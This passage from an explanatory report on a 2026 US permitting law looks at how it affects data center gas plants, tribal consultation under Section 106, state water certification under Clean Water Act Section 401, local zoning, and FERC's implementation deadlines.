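Supporters expect new power lines to push gas plants toward the lower figure, because grid operators use wind and solar power first when it is available. The lines would have this effect only on plants connected to the grid. A gas plant that supplies a data center directly, with no grid connection, has to run whenever the computers do, even when wind power is available elsewhere. If developers build 40 gigawatts of such plants and run them at an average of 70 percent of capacity, the plants will emit roughly 110 million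 tons a year, which equals the entire reduction in the central case from Resources for the Future. Developers could build nearly all of these plants without the Act, but the Act doesn't discourage them, and its grid charge gives developers a small extra reason to stay off the grid.

Opponents also worry that the permit protections will let plants keep running under old pollution limits. Whether that happens depends on how courts read the exception for existing laws, so the first attempt to apply a stricter standard to a protected plant will be important.

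Many on-site plants may be temporary. A developer that buys turbines to avoid a five-year wait for the grid might keep them only as a backup once the connection arrives. Air permits, which often limit a plant's yearly emissions or hours, and the length of gas supply contracts already provide some evidence of how owners plan to use their plants. A 20-year contract suggests that the owner expects to burn gas long after the plant's site is connected to the grid. Actual use will be harder to track because the government's main surveys of power plants have traditionally covered only those connected to the grid.

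## What do tribes, states and neighbors of projects lose or keep?

Under the Act, tribes and states lose some influence over federally approved projects, but local governments keep their control over where data centers can go. Tribes probably lose the most. Federal agencies used to consult them throughout a historic preservation review, but can now apparently reach most of their conclusions before consulting them.

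### How historic preservation review worked

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to consider a project's effect on historic places before approving or funding it. Like NEPA, it sets a procedure but does not forbid harm. IFP, which backed the bill, argues that the process has grown well beyond the modest requirement Congress wrote.

The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (ACHP), an independent federal agency, writes the rules for these reviews. ACHP's *A Brief Explanation of NEPA and Section 106 Reviews* lists the parties an agency consults, including state and tribal historic preservation officers, tribes, Native Hawaiian organizations and local governments. Since 1992 the statute has required agencies to consult any tribe that attaches religious and cultural significance to a historic place, even if the tribe does not own the land.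 The United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund (USET SPF, 2025) told the Senate energy committee that tribal religious practices often require access to sacred sites, some of them on land that tribes no longer hold.

The SunZia power line from New Mexico gave tribes reason to use this law. The Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache Tribe regard the San Pedro Valley in Arizona as a sacred and historic landscape. They argued that the Interior Department let construction begin there without the consultation it had promised in a Section 106 agreement. A district court refused to stop the work and dismissed the case. An appeals court revived it in 2025, after construction was well under way.

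### What changes for tribes

The most detailed criticism of the new process is Barrington (2026), in *BAAJA’s Empty Promises to Tribal Nations*. Barrington works at Cultural Heritage Partners, a law firm, and analyzed the September bill. The table compares that reading with ACHP's 2004 rules:

| Step | 2004 rules | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to review a project | Covers federal projects, funding and permits that could affect historic places | Covers fewer projects |
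| Finding historic places | The agency consults preservation officers and tribes | The agency requests information from tribes and "may consult" them |
| Judging the harm | The agency consults again, and an objection leads to more talks or an ACHP opinion | The agency decides alone |
| Responding to the harm | The parties negotiate ways to avoid or reduce it | Tribes have 30 days to respond to the agency's report, and an official can decide that other considerations matter more |

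The signed law also narrowed which projects need a review and which effects count as harmful, according to *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* (Johansson, 2026).

The 30-day deadline is less of a change than Barrington suggests. The 2004 rules already gave preservation officers 30 days to respond to each finding, and an agency could move on if they missed the deadline. The greater loss is that tribes no longer talk with the agency before it makes each finding. An agency that has already written its report has much less reason to move a road or a transmission tower.

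The September bill also required a protected tribal place to be an identifiable location or feature where an event of continuing religious or cultural significance "occurred". Barrington doubts that this covers a mountain or spring that people use for ceremonies today but do not connect with a particular event. A whole landscape such as the San Pedro Valley might not qualify either.

Under the September bill, Interior would also have to take over any tribal preservation office that missed its deadlines. Barrington blames the delays on a lack of federal money. State offices received $62.15 million in grants and handled 101,200 reviews in fiscal 2025, or at most about $614 in grant money per review. The Act has a section on preservation funding and grants for tribal officers, but Barrington says the September text did not guarantee any money.

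These limits will probably not save much time. Barrington reports that 98 percent of the 120,000 projects reviewed each year end with a finding of no adverse effect, and that only 2.5 percent of manufacturers in an industry survey named Section 106 as their longest approval. Supporters could answer that the reviews create a lot of paperwork for projects that do no harm, though some of those projects presumably do no harm because a review led someone to change the design. The survey figure is also for manufacturers, whose projects are less likely than long power lines to cross a sacred site.

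### Did the sponsors preserve consultation?

Senator Heinrich said in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's release on the November substitute that the bill would "strengthen Tribal consultation". Barrington reports that a spokesperson for Senator Lee said the bill wrote tribal participation in Section 106 into law for the first time. That claim is wrong as a general statement, because the duty to consult has been in the statute since 1992.

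The duty is still there, which gives the sponsors a better argument. Barrington replies that it applies only while an agency is carrying out Section 106, and the bill rewrote what that involves. A tribe left out of the early steps will probably sue under the older duty, and a court will have to decide how that duty applies under the bill's changes.

Supporters also argued that tribes would soon lose more without the bill. In July 2026 ACHP approved a draft rule that would replace step-by-step consultation with a single agency report (Petersen, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *ACHP Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Section 106 Tribal Consultation Regulations*). Barrington writes that IFP thought the bill would lock in protections before ACHP finished the rule. But the draft rule gave tribes 60 days to review an agency's findings, twice as long as the September bill did, and a later administration could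 have repealed the rule much more easily than a statute.

ACHP has not finished that rule. On December 4, it said that the 2004 rules remain in force, but that agencies must follow the Act where the two conflict. It also promised interim guidance. Until ACHP issues that guidance, two agencies could reasonably read the same law and rules differently.

### The tribes' opposition

Barrington reports that nine national and regional tribal organizations called for removing the historic preservation title. The Coalition for Tribal Sovereignty's *BAAJA & Section 106 Resources* (2026) collects letters and statements from individual tribes, including the Crow Creek Sioux, Northern Arapaho, Walker River Paiute and Winnebago. The National Trust for Historic Preservation's *House Passage of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* says the title "fundamentally weakens" a law that also protects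 places with no tribal connection, such as old town centers and battlefields.

Nearly 30 Senate Democrats supported an amendment by Adam Schiff to strike the title. Heinrich rejected it because it would lose Republican votes, according to Heatmap News' *How Tribal Rights Became Central to the Permitting Debate* (2026). Lisa Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chairs the Indian Affairs Committee, worked with Brian Schatz on a narrower change. Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, reportedly wanted to clarify the wording. The Senate passed the bill without voting on any of these proposals.

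The follow-up bill that the Senate passed on December 3 would change some of the title. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, said the changes "may appear responsive" but leave the most serious threats in place, and that tribes had no part in drafting them (NCAI, 2026). The complaint about process is hard to dismiss. The sponsors said they had listened to tribes, yet the main tribal organizations opposed the bill from October until the day Trump signed it.

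Johansson reports that the Act widens tribes' authority to lease their own land and lets qualifying tribal environmental reviews replace some case-by-case federal approvals. A tribe that wants to host a solar farm or data center may therefore be able to reach a deal without waiting for the Interior Department to approve each lease. These changes don't help a tribe concerned about a burial ground 100 miles from its reservation.

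### How a state can block a federal project

Smith (2026), in *New bill slashes tribes' role in projects that impact ancestral sites*, points out that the bill would also reduce tribes' role in decisions about water and wildlife. Tribes' main power over water, which states also hold, is certification under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A developer that needs a federal permit for a project that may discharge into protected waters must first get a certification that the discharge will meet water quality rules. The state usually issues it, though sometimes a tribe or the EPA does (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Water Act Section 401*, 2025).

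A state can certify a project, certify it with conditions, refuse, or waive its right to decide, according to *Weakening Section 401 of the Clean Water Act Eviscerates State Efforts* (2022). If it refuses, the federal agency cannot issue the permit. If it takes more than a year, it loses its right to decide. EPA's *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026) calls this power "a direct grant of authority" to states and approved tribes.

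States attach conditions more often than they refuse projects, and the conditions can be expensive. Constellation Energy agreed to $340 million in improvements at the Conowingo Dam while negotiating a certification with Maryland officials and environmental groups, according to ENR's *EPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals Limits Scope*.

The best-known refusal is New York's, of the Constitution Pipeline, which would have carried gas about 124 miles from Pennsylvania into New York and crossed some 250 streams. The company applied to the state for a certification in August 2013, then withdrew and resubmitted its application twice, restarting the one-year deadline each time. FERC approved the pipeline in 2014, but New York refused the certification in April 2016, saying the company had not supplied enough information about the stream crossings. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2017.

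Another appeals court ruled in 2019, in a case about dams on the Klamath River, that a state could not extend its deadline by agreeing with an applicant to keep withdrawing and resubmitting the application. FERC then decided that New York had waived its rights over the pipeline. But the state's refusal had lasted long enough to make the project much less attractive, and the owners gave up on it in 2020. The pipeline company Williams began trying to revive it in 2025.

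### The new limits on state certification

Geman reports that the Act limits the scope and length of Clean Water Act reviews. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, a state's conditions must be necessary to meet water quality requirements, but the state decides whether they are. In November, the sponsors added the state's power to decide this. They also dropped a rule that conditions had to be consistent with the federal permit. That rule could have kept a state from asking for anything stricter.

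Other November changes deal with incomplete applications, the problem in the New York case. A state can refuse an application for being incomplete, but it must tell the developer what is missing. States also get a transition period to write rules on what a complete application contains. These changes favor states that prepare early, since a clear list of required documents makes a refusal easier to defend.

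The EPA announced separate limits on states on December 2, the day before Trump signed the Act. Under the agency's final rule (EPA, 2026), states can no longer ask a developer to withdraw and resubmit an application. They can consider only whether a discharge from a specific source, such as a pipe, will meet water quality requirements. The Supreme Court allowed more in 1994, when it let Washington State require a minimum river flow at a planned dam, even though the amount of water left in a river is not a discharge.

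Under these rules, New York could still have refused the Constitution Pipeline for lack of information, but it would have had to do so by August 2014 instead of taking two years and eight months. The state would also have found it harder to object to cutting down the streamside trees that keep the water cool.

The EPA rule also excludes the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits from Section 401, because no individual developer applies for them. An interstate pipeline still needs a state certification because it needs FERC's approval. A shorter gas line built within one state to supply a data center might need only a nationwide permit and so avoid certification. A later EPA could reverse this rule, but only Congress can reverse the limits in the Act.

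Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) says the bill "needlessly takes an ax" to the section. Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) argues that the oil and gas industry had sought these changes for years, and that they do little about the delays used to justify the bill. The case for some limit on states' power is stronger than these critics allow, because a state can cite its rivers to block gas it opposes for other reasons, including gas meant for customers in the next state. A firm one-year deadline deals with much of that problem. Narrowing what a state may consider goes further, and the damage falls on states whose rivers run too low or too warm.

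### State officials' objections

Seventeen state attorneys general wrote to Senate leaders on November 9, the day of the first Senate vote. Their legal concerns included the bill's protection of issued permits, its changes to Section 401 and its new limits on NEPA lawsuits. All three affect states directly, because a state that opposes a federal approval often has to sue, as any other opponent would.

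C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, supported the bill but took the letter seriously enough to hire the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze the legal questions. It sent the analysis to committee leaders in both chambers on November 28, after the Senate had passed the bill and three days before the House accepted the text unchanged. It praised the attorneys general for raising "hard questions" on which reasonable states could disagree.

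### What neighbors can still say, and when

Neighbors of a proposed project can still comment on its environmental impact statement. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to ask for comments when they announce such a study. But in 2025 several agencies, including the Interior and Energy departments, stopped guaranteeing a comment period on the draft, so residents may have to comment before they can read what effects the agency expects the project to have.

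Shorter reviews give the public fewer chances to comment. An agency can often choose whether to seek comments on an environmental assessment, and a categorical exclusion usually has no comment period. As more projects qualify for exclusions, fewer people will hear from a federal agency about a project near them.

Comments matter more under the Act because people can generally sue only over issues they raised themselves. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats' summary, people must also take part in the comment period to sue over a state water certification. A neighbor who worries about noise, traffic and a well is safer raising all three, with some evidence for each. Large environmental groups already do this routinely, but a family that learns about a pipeline from a surveyor in its field probably does not.

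A federal agency can designate a county or city as a cooperating agency, which lets the local government help with the study before it is published. The U.S. Senate text includes counties and cities in its definition of a cooperating agency. The federal agency still makes the decision.

The NAACP, which opposed the bill, gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue xAI over gas turbines that the company had installed at its Memphis data center without the public notice and comment that normally come with an air permit. The Act does not change air permits. But after Trump revoked a 1994 order that told agencies to consider harm to minority and low-income communities, NEPA was one of the few ways residents could get such harm into the federal record, and fewer full studies will give them fewer chances to do so.

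### Who decides where a data center goes

State and local governments still control zoning and land use for data centers on private land. The substitute's data center sections cover payment for the grid, data collection and help for communities, and none of its listed sections covers zoning. A county that refuses to rezone a farm can therefore stop a data center even if federal agencies have approved the pipeline and power line that would serve it. The restrictions that voters approved in November 2026 also remain in force.

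A typical rezoning gives neighbors more influence than a federal comment period does. The local government publishes a notice, a planning commission holds a hearing, and elected officials vote. Residents can vote those officials out and, in some places, force a referendum. Officials can also set conditions on noise, building height, water use and backup generators.

Local control over data centers has limits. If the land is already zoned for industry, a developer may need only a building permit, with no hearing. A state legislature can take zoning powers away from its counties. Local rules have much less force on federal land, where the Energy Department is already leasing sites for data centers. And a town that keeps out a data center may still get a power line that serves one in the next county, because FERC can now approve major interstate lines over a state's objection.

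### Help for communities that host data centers

The Act provides technical assistance to local governments through a new Data Center Community Assistance Program. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, says the law's provisions could redefine the industry's relationship with communities. An advice program seems unlikely to change that relationship so much, though good advice could save a small county a lot of money.

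Advisers could help a county negotiate tax breaks, for example. Suppose the county offers a developer a 20-year property tax exemption on equipment. If the owner replaces its AI chips every five years, the county collects no property tax on four generations of chips. An adviser could suggest exempting only the first generation, or asking for a fixed yearly payment instead. Advisers could also check a developer's claims about water use and jobs, or explain which grid costs the local utility might pass on to residents.

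Some members of Congress wanted to do more. On November 18, the day before the Senate passed the permitting bill, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House introduced the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, according to Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026). John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, had already introduced a Senate version. The bill is separate from the permitting law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January if Congress does not pass it first.

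## Who has to carry out the Act, and what could change it?

The limits on lawsuits and the protections for permits already apply. The rules on power lines and data center charges depend on FERC, which has until about March 2028 to finish the most important one. Trump can veto any major rewrite until January 2029, so agencies and judges will probably shape the Act more than Congress does.

### What applies now and what has to wait

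A federal law takes effect when the president signs it unless the text sets another date. Courts can protect an issued permit, or leave it in place while an agency corrects a NEPA study, without waiting for new rules, so developers can presumably rely on both changes already. According to LegiList, the Act also removes permit requirements for onshore oil and gas drilling on nonfederal land. This probably matters most for wells that start on private land and reach federal oil or gas underground.

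Some of the Act's lawsuit rules don't apply to older cases. For large projects in the FAST-41 program, the Act shortens the time to sue only if the agency publishes notice of its decision on or after the date of enactment, according to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*.

Agencies have to act before many of the other changes mean anything. These are the main dates, counted from December 3, 2026:

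| Date | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Permitting agencies | First deadline for common permit data |
| March 3, 2027 | FERC | Proposes the rule on data center costs |
| June 1, 2027 | All federal agencies, including Interior, the Army Corps and the EPA | Finish revising their NEPA procedures |
| June to September 2027 | Developers | Can start filing the new lawsuits over delayed permits |
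| December 3, 2027 | FERC | Acts on grid-enhancing technologies, automated connection studies and state complaints about utilities |
| About March 2028 | FERC | Finishes the rule on data center costs |

The FERC dates come from Camacho and Tamborrino. The February date is less certain because Johansson (2026) took the 60-day deadline in *BAAJA implementation* from a summary of the September bill. Two later deadlines cover whether the main permitting agencies are ready for new software and what that software can do. Johansson points out that an agency could publish data standards on time without working tools.

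The Interior Department's hardest tasks have no single deadline. It has to decide which states can take over endangered species consultations, set up the geothermal task force and process the wind and solar applications it has delayed since 2025.

The Army Corps of Engineers may have less to do at first. It renewed its nationwide permits for five years in early 2026, so the new ten-year term may not matter until 2031 unless the Act also extends permits already in force. The EPA finished its own rule on state water certifications the day before Trump signed the Act. The Act prevails where the two differ, so the EPA may have to revise its rule.

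Most states issue wastewater discharge permits themselves, so some will have to change state rules that still limit those permits to five years. This is in addition to the new rules on complete water certification applications.

### FERC's workload

Camacho and Tamborrino report that FERC must write at least eight rules. Lindsay See, a Republican commissioner, said carrying out the Act "is our 2027 agenda". Matthew Christiansen, formerly FERC's top lawyer, called it the largest workload the agency had ever received and warned that quality can suffer when staff do more work in less time.

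FERC has about 1,500 employees, after losing more than 10 percent of its staff in 2025. When reporters asked whether that was enough, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the commission was "poised to deliver efficient, transparent decisions". The Act has sections on FERC's staffing and fees, which should help. FERC recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, so hiring more engineers doesn't have to add to the federal deficit. But Congress still sets FERC's budget each year.

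The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to authorize money to rebuild the permitting agencies and then provide it. Devin Hartman of the Lighthouse Energy Institute, a think tank, expects FERC to depend heavily on outside organizations to check its ideas. Those with the most engineers and data are utilities, grid operators and technology companies, all of which have money at stake.

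The Data Center Coalition and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, plan to take part in the rulemakings. The coalition wants to "refine and improve upon" the data center provisions. Consumer advocates can also file comments, but few can afford to model a regional grid.

FERC has five seats, and no party can hold more than three. Trump appointed Swett and chooses which commissioner is chair. Democrat David Rosner's term ends on June 30, 2027, between the proposed data center rule and the final one. The Senate confirms commissioners, so from January Trump will need Democratic votes to fill that seat.

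### When will data centers start paying?

Data centers will not start paying as soon as the rule is final. Anyone who objects can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court. Utilities and grid operators also have to file new rates, which FERC must review. Under Order 1920, FERC's 2024 planning rule, they had at least ten months to file, and several grid operators got extensions. On a similar schedule, the first data centers would start paying in late 2028 or in 2029.

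That delay makes it especially important how FERC treats data centers that connect in the meantime. The Berkeley forecast implies about 100 gigawatts of new connections between 2024 and 2030, or around 17 gigawatts a year. If the rule exempted everything connected before the end of 2028, about 33 gigawatts connected in the two years after signing could avoid the charge, and developers would have a reason to rush to connect before the cutoff. FERC could prevent this by covering every data center that connects after December 3, 2026, though companies that had already signed contracts would object that the price had changed.

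FERC also has to decide how to treat a campus split into small sites, which upgrades count as a data center's own, and whether the charge is based on the power a data center reserves or uses. Camacho and Tamborrino write that Congress gave guidelines on such questions but left FERC latitude to fill in the gaps. That latitude helps FERC in court because judges, who no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, still generally respect a choice that Congress clearly left to the agency.

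### FERC's choices on power lines

Each grid operator must combine its planning of new lines with its studies of new power plants, and run the combined process at least every two years, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). Operators have usually done the two separately, so a developer could pay for a small upgrade to connect one wind farm while the grid operator's planners considered a large line nearby. A combined process could find that the large line serves both purposes. FERC will have to decide who pays for such a line.

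FERC can also use the permit for an interstate line to decide how to divide the line's cost. Under the old backstop power, a developer could in theory get a federal permit for a line but have no customers obliged to pay for it. The new permits are for lines that FERC finds "necessary in the national interest", and FERC has considerable discretion over what that means.

Christiansen calls this power a "Sword of Damocles" for utilities. He expects them to build bigger and more useful lines themselves, because otherwise a competitor could get a federal permit. Hartman expects similar pressure on state regulators, who may prefer to approve a route they can influence. If both are right, the power could work even if FERC rarely uses it. But FERC has never issued a backstop permit, and utilities and states may not take the threat seriously until it does.

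### What the October ruling on PJM shows

The Act probably leaves in place a limit on FERC's authority. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting data centers and other large users. The plan included an interim form of service and "bring your own new capacity" rules, and it would have let PJM cut power to large users that had no new generation to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

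PJM wanted the plan because it is short of power plants, and a data center that brings its own supply doesn't make the shortage worse. But the states regulate retail service, and a federally approved rule on which retail customers lose power first comes close to regulating that service.

The Act gives FERC clear authority over what data centers pay for interstate transmission. This should settle most objections that FERC has no power to set these charges. It should also weaken the claim that a charge only for data centers is discriminatory, since Congress singled them out.

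Neither point saves PJM's plan. Charging customers for using a power line is different from making them supply a power plant or disconnecting those that have none. Nothing in the section headings of the U.S. Senate text of November 7 suggests that Congress gave FERC authority over the last two. PJM can still try a narrower plan, or the 13 states it serves could each put similar terms into their utilities' contracts. Going through the states is slow, and a state that wants data centers can refuse.

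### What states must do before customers are protected

The Ratepayer Protection Floor, the Act's set of further customer protections, does not affect customers' bills until a state acts. Usually the state utility commission has to open a case, hear from utilities, data center companies and consumer advocates, and issue an order. The utility then files new contract terms for the commission to approve. In some states the legislature may first have to give the commission more authority.

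When Congress has asked states to consider new electricity standards under a 1978 law, it has typically given them a year to begin and two years to decide. At that pace, many commissions would decide around the end of 2028. States that already have special rates for very large customers can move much faster, perhaps by adding a missing exit fee or a stronger guarantee.

Many customers buy power from city-owned utilities or electric cooperatives, which mostly set their own rates without the commissions. For those customers, a city council or the cooperative's board would have to adopt the protections. Regulators are also often reluctant to reopen a contract that a company relied on when it decided to build a data center, so existing contracts may not get the protections.

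FERC must also write a rule that gives states a new way to complain about utilities, by referring them for federal enforcement. A state commission that found a utility shifting transmission costs onto households could presumably ask FERC to step in, which would be more useful than filing comments with federal regulators.

### What Trump and the Democrats plan to do

At the signing, Trump promised more investment in infrastructure than the country has seen since it built the interstate highways. Portuondo reports that White House officials present the law as a response to the cost of living and say it will raise wages and domestic energy production after the war in Iran pushed up gas prices. Trump also described the law as a way to compete with China, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast.

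Democrats have promised rigorous oversight, Geman reports. From January, Whitehouse, who wants the law to produce more renewable energy, is in line to lead the Senate committee that oversees the EPA and much of the Army Corps' work. Heinrich is in line to lead the one that oversees FERC and Interior. Both senators will want to show that their law works. In the House, the likely chair of the Natural Resources Committee is Jared Huffman, who fought the bill and has good reason to look for damage it causes.

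Committee chairs can demand documents, issue subpoenas and make officials explain a delay in public. That may be enough to get a permit issued when it lacks only a signature. It is much less likely to change a policy the president cares about, and fights over subpoenas can last longer than a two-year Congress. Democrats have more leverage when Trump needs something from them, such as a confirmation or a spending bill.

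### Where lawsuits are likely

Neither Geman's nor Portuondo's report on the signing mentions a lawsuit against the Act itself. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win because Congress can narrow environmental laws it wrote. The 17 state attorneys general who objected before passage are more likely to challenge how agencies apply the Act. NEPA claims against agency regulations go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so that court will probably hear the first disputes over the new review procedures.

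Where the Act is unclear, judges will have little to guide them. Earthjustice pointed out in November that the bill had no hearings or committee reports, which courts often consult in such cases. It also found that the one-year deadline for permits that need no NEPA study might cover broadcasting licenses, workplace safety approvals and security clearances for buildings. The sponsors probably did not intend that, but a company waiting for one of those decisions could sue and ask a judge to read the law literally.

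Courts could also disagree about permit protection, because developers can sue either in Washington or where the project is. Until appeals courts or the Supreme Court settle the question, whether a wind farm's permit is protected could depend on which judge hears the case.

### Could the next Congress rewrite it?

The current Congress may amend the Act for the first time before its term ends. The House has scheduled the follow-up bill, which would exempt some data centers, for around December 8. The bill lapses if it has not become law by January 3, when the new Congress begins.

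Democrats could bring back the proposals that never got a vote, such as removing the historic preservation title or protecting clean energy grants. Trump would probably veto most of them. Overriding a veto would take 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes, but only 176 House members and 33 senators voted against the permitting bill. Even with the seats Democrats gained in November, opponents would need many Republicans, as well as Democrats who supported the law.

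The president can also veto attempts by Congress to cancel new agency rules, which a 1996 law allows by simple majority in both chambers. If agencies finish rules late in 2028, the Congress that meets in 2029 could reject them, and a new president might not veto the rejection. FERC's data center rule should be safe from this unless FERC finishes it more than a few months late.

Spending bills are a more realistic way to change the Act before then. Trump needs them to keep the government open, so Democrats could attach a narrow change, such as money for tribal preservation offices or a ban on using funds to delay wind reviews. Republicans would want something in return. The Democratic majority can also block changes Trump might want, including weaker protections for wind permits.

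If Bookbinder is right about the permit protections, a future pollution law that doesn't mention the Act might not apply to projects that already hold permits. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later law could cover those projects by saying so plainly, if its sponsors had the votes and a president willing to sign it.
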